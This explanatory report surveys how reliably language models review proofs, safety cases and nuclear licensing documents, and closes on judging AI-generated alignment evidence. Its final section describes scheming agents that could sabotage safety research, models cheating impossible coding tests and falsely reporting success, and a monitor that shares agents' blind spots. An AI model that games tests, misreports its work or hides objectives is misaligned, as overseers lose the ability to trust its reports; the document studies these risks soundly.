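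A simple test can expose some flaws. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* includes a 2015 conjecture about handing out items that arrive in random order. Under the conjecture, a certain average gain from copying an item to the end of the line is never larger than the gain from moving it there. A model produced a counterexample with three items and two recipients. Averaged over all six orders, copying gives 122.6/6, or about 20.43, and moving gives 20.3. The researchers verified the arithmetic by hand, without needing to trust the model's reasoning.

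Naskrecki builds his workflow around such tests. The agents must return an exact witness, meaning a specific case in which the claim fails, and a control that shows the test can tell a failure from a success. One witness is a pair of printable, equal-length messages that a signature scheme hashes to the same digest. Anyone can check it by computing both digests. A researcher then decides whether the evidence amounts to a break, a lesser defect or a gap in what the claim covers.

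An exact test may also settle only part of the question. In *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, Zheng (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine a published proof in mathematical analysis that depends on a large computation. The audit found 11 defects that affect the proof, and exact counterexamples to several of its bounds. The journal version had corrected none of them. Zheng concludes that the computation does not prove the claimed result, but the intended theorem may still be true. In the SNARG case, a witness (a value of r for which two shadows differ) would have shown that the construction did not meet the definition, but it took an expert to confirm that the security proof needed the stronger property.

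People also have to judge how serious a flaw is. zkSecurity describes an AI agent that found a flaw in a Cloudflare cryptographic function that checks many signatures at once. The function was secure only if all the messages were different, and nothing enforced this. Koblitz and Menezes describe a similar problem in an RSA batch scheme. The agent rated the Cloudflare bug as medium, zkSecurity reported it as critical, and Cloudflare rated it high.

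### Elaborate and simple requests

Woodruff, Guan and Yogev believe that their prompt mattered and that asking a model to "check the proof" tends to produce a superficial review. They report no comparison of prompts on the SNARG paper, and the evidence from related work is mixed.

*From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026) gives qualified support for careful prompting. The study gave AI reviewers a complete hardware design for post-quantum cryptography in 12 separate sessions. The part that checks signatures had two flaws, both missing checks on values in the signature. Of the six sessions that used a plain request, three found one flaw and one found the other. All six sessions that used a more pointed prompt found both flaws, but that prompt included claims about the design that drew attention to the flawed parts. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the plain request as their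 main measure, since someone reviewing a new design doesn't know which parts are flawed.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. In a logic bug, software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, without necessarily crashing. These bugs resemble flaws in proofs because no general automatic test detects them.

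Both studies concern code or hardware, and neither shows which prompt works best on a cryptographic proof. A reviewer can reasonably start with a plain request, then ask pointed questions about the most important steps. These questions are easy to write for a security proof because every reduction needs the same checks on what it receives and what the attacker sees.

Structure may help more in checking a model's explanation. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) studied models that say whether code is vulnerable and explain why. The explanations contained flawed reasoning just as often when the verdict was right as when it was wrong. The researchers' auditing system compares each explanation with the source code and uses mostly fixed rules to look for eight defined kinds of error. It caught 87 percent of the reasoning errors that model judges missed when they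 read the explanations freely. So a reviewer who has confirmed a model's verdict should still check its reasons, because they are the part of a proof that other people will reuse.

### Nine judges with about two votes

One remedy for an unreliable reviewer is to use several, which works well if their mistakes are independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives the calculation for mistakes that are not independent.

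Suppose each of two reviewers misses a certain kind of error with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. This correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same errors. Then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, they will both miss 4 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss 12 percent, and with a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

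For n reviewers with the same correlation between every pair, the number of effective votes is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent reviewers whose average vote would be equally reliable. With ρ = 0.5, nine reviewers count as 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 here, so even a thousand such reviewers would count as fewer than two.

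Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine model judges from seven families had roughly two effective votes. By the formula, that means a correlation of about 0.44 between their errors. Using models from different companies evidently did not make the errors independent. The correlation may be different for cryptographic proofs, but none of these studies measured it there.

Engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written separately from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The later theoretical explanation was that some inputs are hard for everyone. Reviewers, whether human or AI, can therefore miss the same difficult step even if they have nothing else in common.

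*Dependency-Aware ROM/CBD Correctness Bounds for ML-KEM-768 at the Heuristic Failure Scale* (2026) is about how often decryption fails in ML-KEM. GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the derivations, and Claude Opus 5 and Mistral Medium 3.5 then reviewed selected ones. The paper treated an issue as closed only after human review or a calculation that others could run, and listed the rest as open limitations. It states that agreement between the models was not a criterion for proof, because model families can share training data and weaknesses.

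zkSecurity has noticed in its own audits that a review works better when a different agent or model does it, but is unsure whether the effect is real. Even if it is, a vote is the wrong way to combine the results. In the hardware study, only one of six plain sessions noticed one of the missing checks, so a majority vote would have dismissed a real flaw. It makes more sense to collect every flaw that any session reports and test each one, although this also collects every false alarm.

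### How often model graders accept wrong findings

In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) measured how reliably models grade reports about flaws in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that often control money. The grader gets a description of a known flaw and an auditor's report, and decides whether the report identifies that flaw. For each of 120 known flaws, they had GPT-5 write three descriptions: a slightly altered one that was still right, a wrong one, and a wrong one that began by claiming to match the answer.

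| Grader | Right findings accepted | Wrong findings accepted | Wrong findings accepted when they claimed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 120 of 120 | 3 of 120 (2.5%) | 4 of 120 (3.3%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 120 of 120 | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | 1 of 120 (0.8%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 120 of 120 | 1 of 120 (0.8%) | 1 of 120 (0.8%) |

All three graders accepted the same supposedly wrong finding, which was probably too close to the real flaw to count as wrong. The two newer models' true error rate on this test may therefore be even lower.

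These rates apply only to a grader that already has the answer. The same study also asked models to find the flaws themselves. GPT-5.3-Codex, which made at most one mistake per 120 reports as a grader, found no more than 35 of the 120 flaws in any configuration. The best system, which used Claude Opus 4.6, found 57. These models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones probably find more. Still, a model's accuracy as a grader is clearly a poor guide to its ability as a reviewer. Wang and colleagues' grader, whose scores for cryptographic proofs agreed closely with experts' scores, also had a reference solution and a scoring guide.

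Peng and colleagues' scores for finding flaws did not penalize false alarms, so they leave open the same question as the SNARG case. The researchers advise audit firms to use agents as a first filter for common faults, and to have people supply knowledge of the particular system and weed out false alarms.

*VeriLoop* (2026) counted false alarms in a small test on 16 sets of AI-generated research files, seven of which had defects such as coding errors or contradictory numbers. Fixed checks alone blocked five of the seven. When a model also audited the files, the system caught all seven and passed all nine clean sets. When the researchers treated every numerical warning as a reason to reject, only seven of the nine clean sets passed. Seven defective sets are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably, since a reviewer that catches only 65 percent of defects would catch seven in a row about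 one time in twenty.

### People working with an audit agent

If people have to make the final decision, we also need to know whether a model's help improves their judgment. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this on scientific research done by AI agents. Their system saves a record of every step, and a separate audit agent can search that record, trace a claim to its evidence and rerun an analysis. The researchers planted errors and asked people to find them. Some could question the audit agent, while others had only the paper and the code.

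Participants with the audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as those without it. The share of their reports that matched a planted error was also nine times as high, so they did not find more errors simply by reporting more. A fixed auditor without human help scored 96.5 percent on F1, a measure that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reports that are right.

Ratios this large probably reflect a real benefit, but they are large partly because the other group found so little. The group with an agent's help also had access, through the agent, to the full record of the research, so the comparison doesn't show how much the help and the record each contributed. A written security proof usually comes without such a record.

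Planted errors can also differ from natural ones. In *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents*, each planted flaw changed a single line, whereas some of the original flaws were that the design lacked whole mechanisms. The worst gaps in security proofs are often omissions too. An audit agent that is good at noticing altered numbers may be worse at noticing that nobody proved a necessary step.

None of these experiments gave people an argument that was wrong but persuasive. Peng and colleagues came closest with the reports that falsely claimed to match the answer, but they tested models rather than people. A model's draft of a security proof is likely to be fluent and use the right terms whether or not it is correct, so a reviewer who is tired or outside their own field could accept it because it reads well. An audit agent could make this worse by convincingly defending a bad step.

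### Arranging a review

The evidence best supports having a model search for flaws and an expert confirm what it reports. This worked in the SNARG case, and the study of DiscoveryAgent found a large benefit from a similar division of work. Asking for a witness wherever one is possible, and for the source of each theorem, saves the expert time. Running several sessions is also reasonable, provided someone follows up any flaw that only one session reports.

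There is much less support for relying on a model's report that it found nothing wrong. In the hardware study, five of six plain sessions missed one of the flaws. If we assume that a session would always report nothing when that flaw is absent, Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of the weight of evidence for a clean report is (1 − 5/6) / (1 + 5/6), or about 0.09 on a scale where 1 is conclusive. For the flaw that half the sessions found, it is about 0.33. These numbers come from very few sessions and will be higher for a better reviewer, but an author should not present a model's clean report as an expert's approval.

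This work does not directly test several arrangements that people may want to use, including approval of a proof by a vote among models and a model's review of a cryptographic proof without a reference answer. It also does not compare experts working alone with experts helped by a model on the same set of flawed and sound security proofs. Cryptographers could draw on the dozens of flawed proofs that Koblitz and Menezes list for such an experiment, although current models may have read about those errors in training. Proofs whose flaws became public only after a model's training would make a fairer test.

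## Reviewing a safety case drafted with a language model

A safety case can be hard to judge from the document alone, because it often leaves out facts about the aircraft, pump or reactor that a reviewer needs to tell how well the evidence supports a claim. Safety cases also tend to be long. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions an air traffic control system whose case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

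### A small case in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the subclaims support a claim, and a circle holds a solution, which is a piece of evidence. A hollow diamond under a goal means that the author has not yet supported that goal.

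One of the cases in Yu and colleagues' study is for a pump that gives hospital patients pain relief. A much smaller case for such a pump might look like this:

- Goal G1: The pump is acceptably safe for pain relief on a hospital ward.
  - Strategy S1: Show that the pump controls every hazard on the hazard list.
    - Goal G2: The pump does not deliver too much of the drug.
      - Solution Sn1: Tests in which the pump stopped whenever the flow exceeded a limit.
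    - Goal G3: The pump does not deliver too little of the drug without warning.
      - Solution Sn2: Tests in which an alarm sounded whenever the flow fell below the programmed rate.

The GSN standard has two kinds of defeater. A rebuttal is an argument that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the support for a claim may not be good enough.

| Element | Possible defeater | Kind | Where a reviewer might learn of it |
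|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim G1 | A patient came to harm while a pump of this model was working normally | Rebuttal | Hospital incident records |
| Strategy S1 | The hazard list leaves out air bubbles in the line | Undercutting | People who know how infusions go wrong |
| Subclaim G2 | If a nurse enters the wrong drug strength, the patient gets too much at a permitted flow | Rebuttal | Watching nurses program the pump |
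| Evidence Sn1 | Engineers ran the tests with water, which flows differently from the drug | Undercutting | The full test report |

The diagram shows none of these problems. Every goal has support, every label is unique, and the evidence appears to match the claims.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up a safety case for the fleet and presented it as showing that the Nimrod was acceptably safe to operate.

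In an independent review published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Fuel had either overflowed during refuelling or leaked, and had reached a very hot air duct. Someone who studied either system alone could miss the danger, because it came from the fuel and the duct being so close together.

BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, but presented the work as complete without making this clear. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the safety case without reading BAE's reports. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

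Even conscientious reviewers can end up checking a safety case's presentation instead of its argument. Yu and colleagues note that this can happen when reviewers have to dig the argument out of hundreds of pages, a problem the GSN standard warns about and calls "industrial archaeology". This is a particular risk with a language model's draft, which will usually be well presented.

### What models write

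There is little published evidence on how well language models draft whole safety cases. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) summarizes two earlier studies. Sivakumar and colleagues had moderate success generating cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) with GPT-4, but the model's knowledge of the relevant fields was incomplete. Odu and colleagues found in 2025 that the output of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o was "relatively good", but not good enough to certify a critical system without human work.

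In March 2025, Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA reviewed studies of using language models to generate safety arguments. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, say the review found no substantiated evidence that the models can do this properly, and no study of how automation affects the people who supervise it. Yu and colleagues describe the review more neutrally, as a call for further research before giving a definite answer. The review doesn't show that today's models can't write a good safety case, but anyone who relies on a model to write one still needs evidence that it can.

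The most detailed ratings are for defeaters. In 2024, Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 write 172 defeaters for parts of two real cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. A complete defeater explains what the flaw is, where in the case it lies and why it matters. Two reviewers scored each of these three elements 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

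One cruise-control defeater was that the effectiveness of the radar and machine-learning system was uncertain. It scored 1 for "what" because the doubt was vague, and 0 for "where" because it wasn't tied to a claim. It still scored 2 for "why" because it included the reason that engineers can't predict failures in a system whose inner workings nobody has analyzed. A better defeater, for the collider, was that a particular claim relied entirely on a single system to detect beam loss. It scored 2 for both "what" and "where".

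According to Rohlinger and colleagues' figures, each reviewer rated between a quarter and a third of the reasons as generic. They also cite Graydon's observation that such studies tend to treat hazards and failures as defeaters, though these are different from flaws in logic. In the pump case, "the flow sensor may fail" is a hazard, whereas "the tests used water" is a flaw in the argument. A long list of hazards can make a case look thoroughly challenged even if nobody has questioned its reasoning.

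These ratings cover only what GPT-4 wrote, so they can't show which hazards it missed. A hazard that comes from two systems interacting, as on the Nimrod, is easy to leave out, and leaving it out would not affect the scores. The ratings also do little to measure whether evidence supports a claim. The reactor draft produced by a tool from the company Everstar shows how that can go wrong, since a tool that confuses safety limits with operating ranges can cite a real number from a real document to support the wrong claim.

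### Automatic grading of defeaters

The two reviewers often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measure this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers gave the reasons in the cruise-control defeaters the same score in 42 of 75 cases, so the observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.56. With so many top scores (55 from one reviewer and 50 from the other), chance alone would produce an agreement of about 0.57. Kappa is therefore about −0.02. The reviewers agreed on roughly how many reasons were good but not on which ones. The highest kappa for any part of the defeaters was 0.44.

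To grade defeaters more consistently, Rohlinger and colleagues trained small classifiers, mainly on defeaters whose scores the reviewers agreed on. They then tested the classifiers on 92 defeaters, most of which had divided the reviewers. The classifiers work from a numerical representation of the text, and some also measure how closely a defeater's wording matches the part of the case it challenges. The paper reports an average F1 of 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

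That figure is less impressive than it looks because a grade seems to count as right if it matches either reviewer's. Neither reviewer gave a 0 for "what" or "why" in the test set, so whenever they disagreed, either a 1 or a 2 would count as right. Against one reviewer at a time, the classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It also gave the top score 92 percent of the time, compared with 55 and 68 percent for the two reviewers, so it would filter out very few weak defeaters.

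The paper also reports that the classifier agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other. But this was an easy standard to beat, because the test set consisted largely of defeaters the reviewers had disagreed about. Rohlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are small, that low scores are rare in the data, and that the classifiers sometimes miss critical facts about the system.

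### Four models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could review safety cases that people had written. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash four published cases, covering the pump, a lane management system for cars, the part of a self-driving system that predicts how other road users will move, and the security of a messaging server.

Each review covered one of the four stages in the GSN standard. A reviewer first identifies the argument, then checks its structure, then checks whether it is clear and complete, and finally judges whether it is convincing. The models got a plain request, a request with step-by-step instructions, or the same instructions with a worked example. Running each combination five times produced 960 reviews.

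One researcher rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for detail, coherence and usefulness. Coherence here means freedom from invented or false content. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall, with an average of 1.95 when it had the instructions and the example, and 2.92 with the plain request. These are its scores with the example:

| Stage of the review | Detail | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
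| Working out the argument | 1.30 | 1.95 | 2.80 |
| Structure | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Clarity and completeness | 1.25 | 2.10 | 3.00 |
| Whether the argument is convincing | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 |

The reviews were detailed at every stage but clearly useful only for structure, so a reader can't judge such a review by how thorough it sounds.

The models made mistakes even on structure. The published pump case has two goals labelled G3. The first, about giving too much of the drug, has no support, while the second, about giving too little, is supported. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first lacked support, but Gemini wrongly reported that both did. All four models sometimes missed unsupported goals or failed to list every duplicated label. When they judged clarity, they tended to criticize documents that the cases mentioned but the models had not received.

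The models also graded each case. Their average grades were similar, but their agreement on individual cases was close to chance. Models can give different grades and still miss the same problem, so a panel of them would not necessarily catch more flaws than a single model.

No public set of safety cases comes with a full list of known flaws, so Yu and colleagues couldn't measure what share of the flaws the models found. They also warn that the ratings are subjective and that some of the cases may have been in the models' training data. They conclude that models can help human reviewers but can't replace them. All four models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer structural mistakes, but they would still lack the contents of any test report they weren't given.

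### What a tool can check

An ordinary program can do much of the structural check without a language model. It can confirm that every label is unique, that every goal leads to evidence or has a diamond, that no claim supports itself in a circle, and that every cited document exists in the stated version. GPT-4.1 found all five duplicated labels in the pump case on one run, but a short script would find them every time.

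Language models are well suited to tracing claims through long documents. A model can find the passage in a test report that is supposed to support a claim, and a person can then read that passage in a minute. The person should also read the surrounding text, because the conditions of a test may be on a different page from its result.

Checking whether the evidence is sufficient is harder. The GSN standard lists six things to consider: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. For the pump, coverage includes whether the hazard list is complete, and dependency includes whether one faulty sensor could undermine both sets of tests. A model can generate such questions. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the self-driving case used the same operating logs to support two goals, and generated a question about whether the logs covered both design and operation. To answer it, someone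 has to read the logs and know which driving situations should be in them.

Counting the open hazards in the Nimrod safety case would have shown that there were too many to call it complete. Finding the fire hazard required knowing where escaped fuel could go and how hot the duct became. A reviewer with only the document could not have learned these facts if it omitted them.

### Reactor applications drafted with AI

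The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is under pressure to cut approval times for new reactors to 18 months, as Murphy (2026) reports in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, contrasts this goal with the seven years and $500 million that the company NuScale needed around 2020. Dave, who works at a national laboratory, analyzed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that exchanges of information, such as the NRC's requests for more detail, dominate the process.

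Applicants can use AI to draft their documents, and the NRC can use it to review them.

Everstar's demonstration was of the first kind. The tool had instructions to include only what it could cite. The Department of Energy says the tool also identified information that the application would need but the sources lacked. A spokesperson told Nuclear News that the draft was incomplete because the source documents were incomplete, and that this was "not a failure of the tool". Incomplete sources are a fair explanation for gaps in the draft, but not for confusing a safety limit with an operating range.

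The department plans to have a second AI agent compare such drafts with NRC guidance. The comparison could catch a missing section, but a draft can follow the guidance throughout and still contain a wrong limit.

The department wants AI to write first drafts so that experts can concentrate on refining and reviewing them. Guerra and Khlaaf object that the department misunderstands what licensing is for. In their view, writing the documents is how an applicant makes sure that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. They criticize a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks a model to describe an image from a plant's renewal application, because nobody who needs to ask that should be working on the application. They also argue that people tend to trust automated output, and that checking fluent text for subtle errors could take longer than writing it.

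Some of their evidence is too old to tell us much about current models, such as a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. But their point about understanding doesn't depend on accuracy, because even a perfect draft wouldn't show that the operator understands the plant. This point applies less to Everstar's demonstration, where experts had done the analysis before the tool started, but it would apply fully if an applicant also had a model do the hazard analysis.

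### AI inside the regulator

The NRC says it uses AI to support its staff. Its *How We Are Using AI*, last updated in January 2026, lists four uses and states that AI is "not used as a substitute for professional judgment". Two were in operation at the time: Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for routine office work, and SimplifAI, an internal chatbot meant partly for licensing work. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model and draws its answers from NRC documents instead of the web. Staff can choose whether to use it.

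Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, told FedScoop in March that the four entries combined many smaller uses, most of them still pilots. The NRC planned to extend AI in 2026 to licensing, inspections and acceptance reviews, which decide whether an application is complete enough to examine. By November, NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) listed "strengthening the review of complex license applications" among the benefits. (The new name follows a presidential order and refers to the same technology.)

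In June, Sall said that AI was already shortening reviews. Graham (2026) puts the reduction at months in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. The NRC reviewed TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in 18 months instead of the planned 27, and it finished all six completed reviews on its published list early. But it had finished at least four of the six before SimplifAI was launched in August 2025, so AI can't be the main reason those were early. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) describes improvements at the NRC that were already shortening reviews without making its evaluations less diligent. AI may have saved time since SimplifAI's launch, but the published schedules don't separate its effect from other improvements.

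AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI makes mistakes in licensing more likely. The case for a ban is stronger for applicants than for the NRC, because applicants have the duty to understand the plant. An NRC engineer who asks SimplifAI how an earlier application dealt with a similar valve is not avoiding that duty, but may still trust a wrong answer, especially if a deadline is close and opening the original document would take another hour.

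## Judging AI-generated evidence that an AI system is safe

An engineer who doubts an AI-drafted claim about a reactor valve can test the valve. It is much harder to test whether an advanced AI system would do serious harm if it had the chance, because nobody can safely give it one. Developers rely instead on alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how to tell whether they do. AI agents now carry out some of this research, so the evidence that one AI system is safe may come from another.

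### Using one system to assess the next

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines a plan to hand more and more alignment research to AI agents. People first satisfy themselves that one agent is not scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of that agent then help with research on a more capable successor. This research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the successor goes into use and helps assess the next agent.

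If the first agent is scheming, it could sabotage the research. The research could also fail to find a way to align the successor, but then the developers would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both problems aside and argue that agents with no hidden objective could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

### Why reviewers might miss the errors

AI agents already do well on research tasks where experts agree on what counts as success, such as writing a valid proof or a program that runs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. Other tasks depend on judgement, such as deciding how far a good score on an honesty test can be used to predict a system's behaviour after release. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research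 includes many of these tasks, and that people make systematic errors when judging many of them.

Bowkis and colleagues draw their evidence from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. Later experiments corrected them, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that science can progress despite poor individual judgement only if people survive their mistakes long enough to notice them. They add that an overconfident safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone notices the error. This argument is convincing for systems that could cause a catastrophe, but less so for today's. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions often appear in their written reasoning or their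 actions are obviously deceptive.

The next premise is that developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the 50 easy ones and 10 percent of the 50 hard ones, or 50 in all. If training reduces each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the next batch of work will contain 5 easy errors and 45 hard ones, and reviewers will catch only 9. Judged by the errors they catch, the work will look more than five times better, but the number they miss will have fallen only from 50 to 41.

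Bowkis and colleagues support this premise with figures from the developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. These figures show that models cut corners on hard tasks, but they are weak evidence that errors concentrate where reviewers can't see them, because the developers caught this behavior. An experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose would provide better evidence. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would look for them with AI help.

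They also expect agents to make mistakes that people would not make. In their hypothetical example, an agent names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. The errors language models make in security proofs are some evidence against this expectation, since each kind had a close counterpart in human work. However, those errors came from tasks with a reference answer or a verifier, and they include only errors that people recognized.

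Finally, the solutions for very capable systems may rest on concepts or patterns that people can't follow. This is a prediction, and Bowkis and colleagues have no example yet. People can sometimes rely on an argument without following it, as with the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. That worked because experts could read the theorem's statement and run independent checkers on the proof. Nobody has an agreed formal statement of "this system is not scheming", so experts couldn't check an argument for it in this way. Developers could refuse to rely on any argument they can't follow, but they would then have to do without the solutions that depend on such arguments.

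### Ten studies with the same weakness

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming is very unlikely. But they might all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

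Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, so the ones here are purely illustrative. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of scheming before anyone tests it. An agent that isn't scheming passes every study, and a scheming agent has a 20 percent chance of passing any one study. If q is the chance that a scheming agent passes all n studies, then after n passes

P(scheming) = q / (1 + q)

With independent studies, q = 0.2ⁿ. Now suppose instead that the studies share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming agent passes them all. If it is true, a scheming agent passes each study with probability 1/9, independently of the others. Then

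q = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ

For a single study this is still 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so someone who examined the studies one at a time would find them equally reliable in both cases.

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming, independent studies | Chance of scheming, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 9.1% |

When the studies share the assumption, the chance that the agent is scheming never falls below one in eleven, however many studies it passes. Adding one study that doesn't depend on the assumption, with the same 20 percent chance of missing a scheming agent, would lower it to about 2 percent. A reviewer should therefore ask for a different kind of evidence before asking for more studies that share the assumption.

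In practice, nobody knows how likely a shared assumption is to be false, and people may not notice that the studies share one. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at once.

Human researchers' errors can also be correlated, because they share assumptions and biases. Bowkis and colleagues think the problem will be worse with agents, because copies of one model have the same weights and training data and can produce far more papers than people can compare. The finding that nine model judges were equivalent to about two independent ones suggests that the concern is realistic, although that study measured judges, not research papers. An agent could be asked to pick out a few decisive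 papers, which would be easier to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents reliable at such judgements, but neither is ready. The first is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But an agent trained this way learns what the tests measure, which may not be honesty. The second is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to judge only one crucial step. Existing methods of this kind have no good way to combine correlated estimates. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from safety-case practice, where Bloomfield and Rushby have proposed mapping the dependencies between pieces of evidence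 in a network of probabilities.

### Restricting agents to problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoid much of this difficulty by choosing problems that benchmarks can score. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning as a reason for the choice, since they can then use benchmark scores instead of fallible human judgement to tell whether a method works. They did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

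The experiment covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find ways to train a small language model to behave better. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

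The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one scores 0.8, with an optimum of 1, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure has three to five such benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. A poor result on one benchmark lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers the ordinary average. For example, results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of about 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4.

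Several safeguards made it harder to get a high score by cheating. The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark for each failure stayed entirely hidden from them. The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Before training, each agent also had to write a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the results.

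For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length. Agents that targeted only one benchmark didn't find methods that generalized, so the variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered.

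Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. On three of them, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. In a more informative comparison, 30 agent runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

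### What a benchmark score leaves open

These results show that agents can reduce failures that people have already identified and can measure. They do not show that the trained models are safe, because a model could improve on all ten failures and still have another that nobody has thought to test for. The deception benchmarks also cover less than the concern about scheming, since they test whether a model states something false under pressure and not whether it pursues a hidden plan over a long period.

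The hidden benchmark and the audits reduce the risk that a method works only on particular questions. But people chose the benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.8 both invented the methods and monitored them for cheating, so the monitor may share the agents' blind spots. In a further experiment on two larger models, the agents spent a week working directly to improve Petri scores, so Petri could no longer serve as a separate test.

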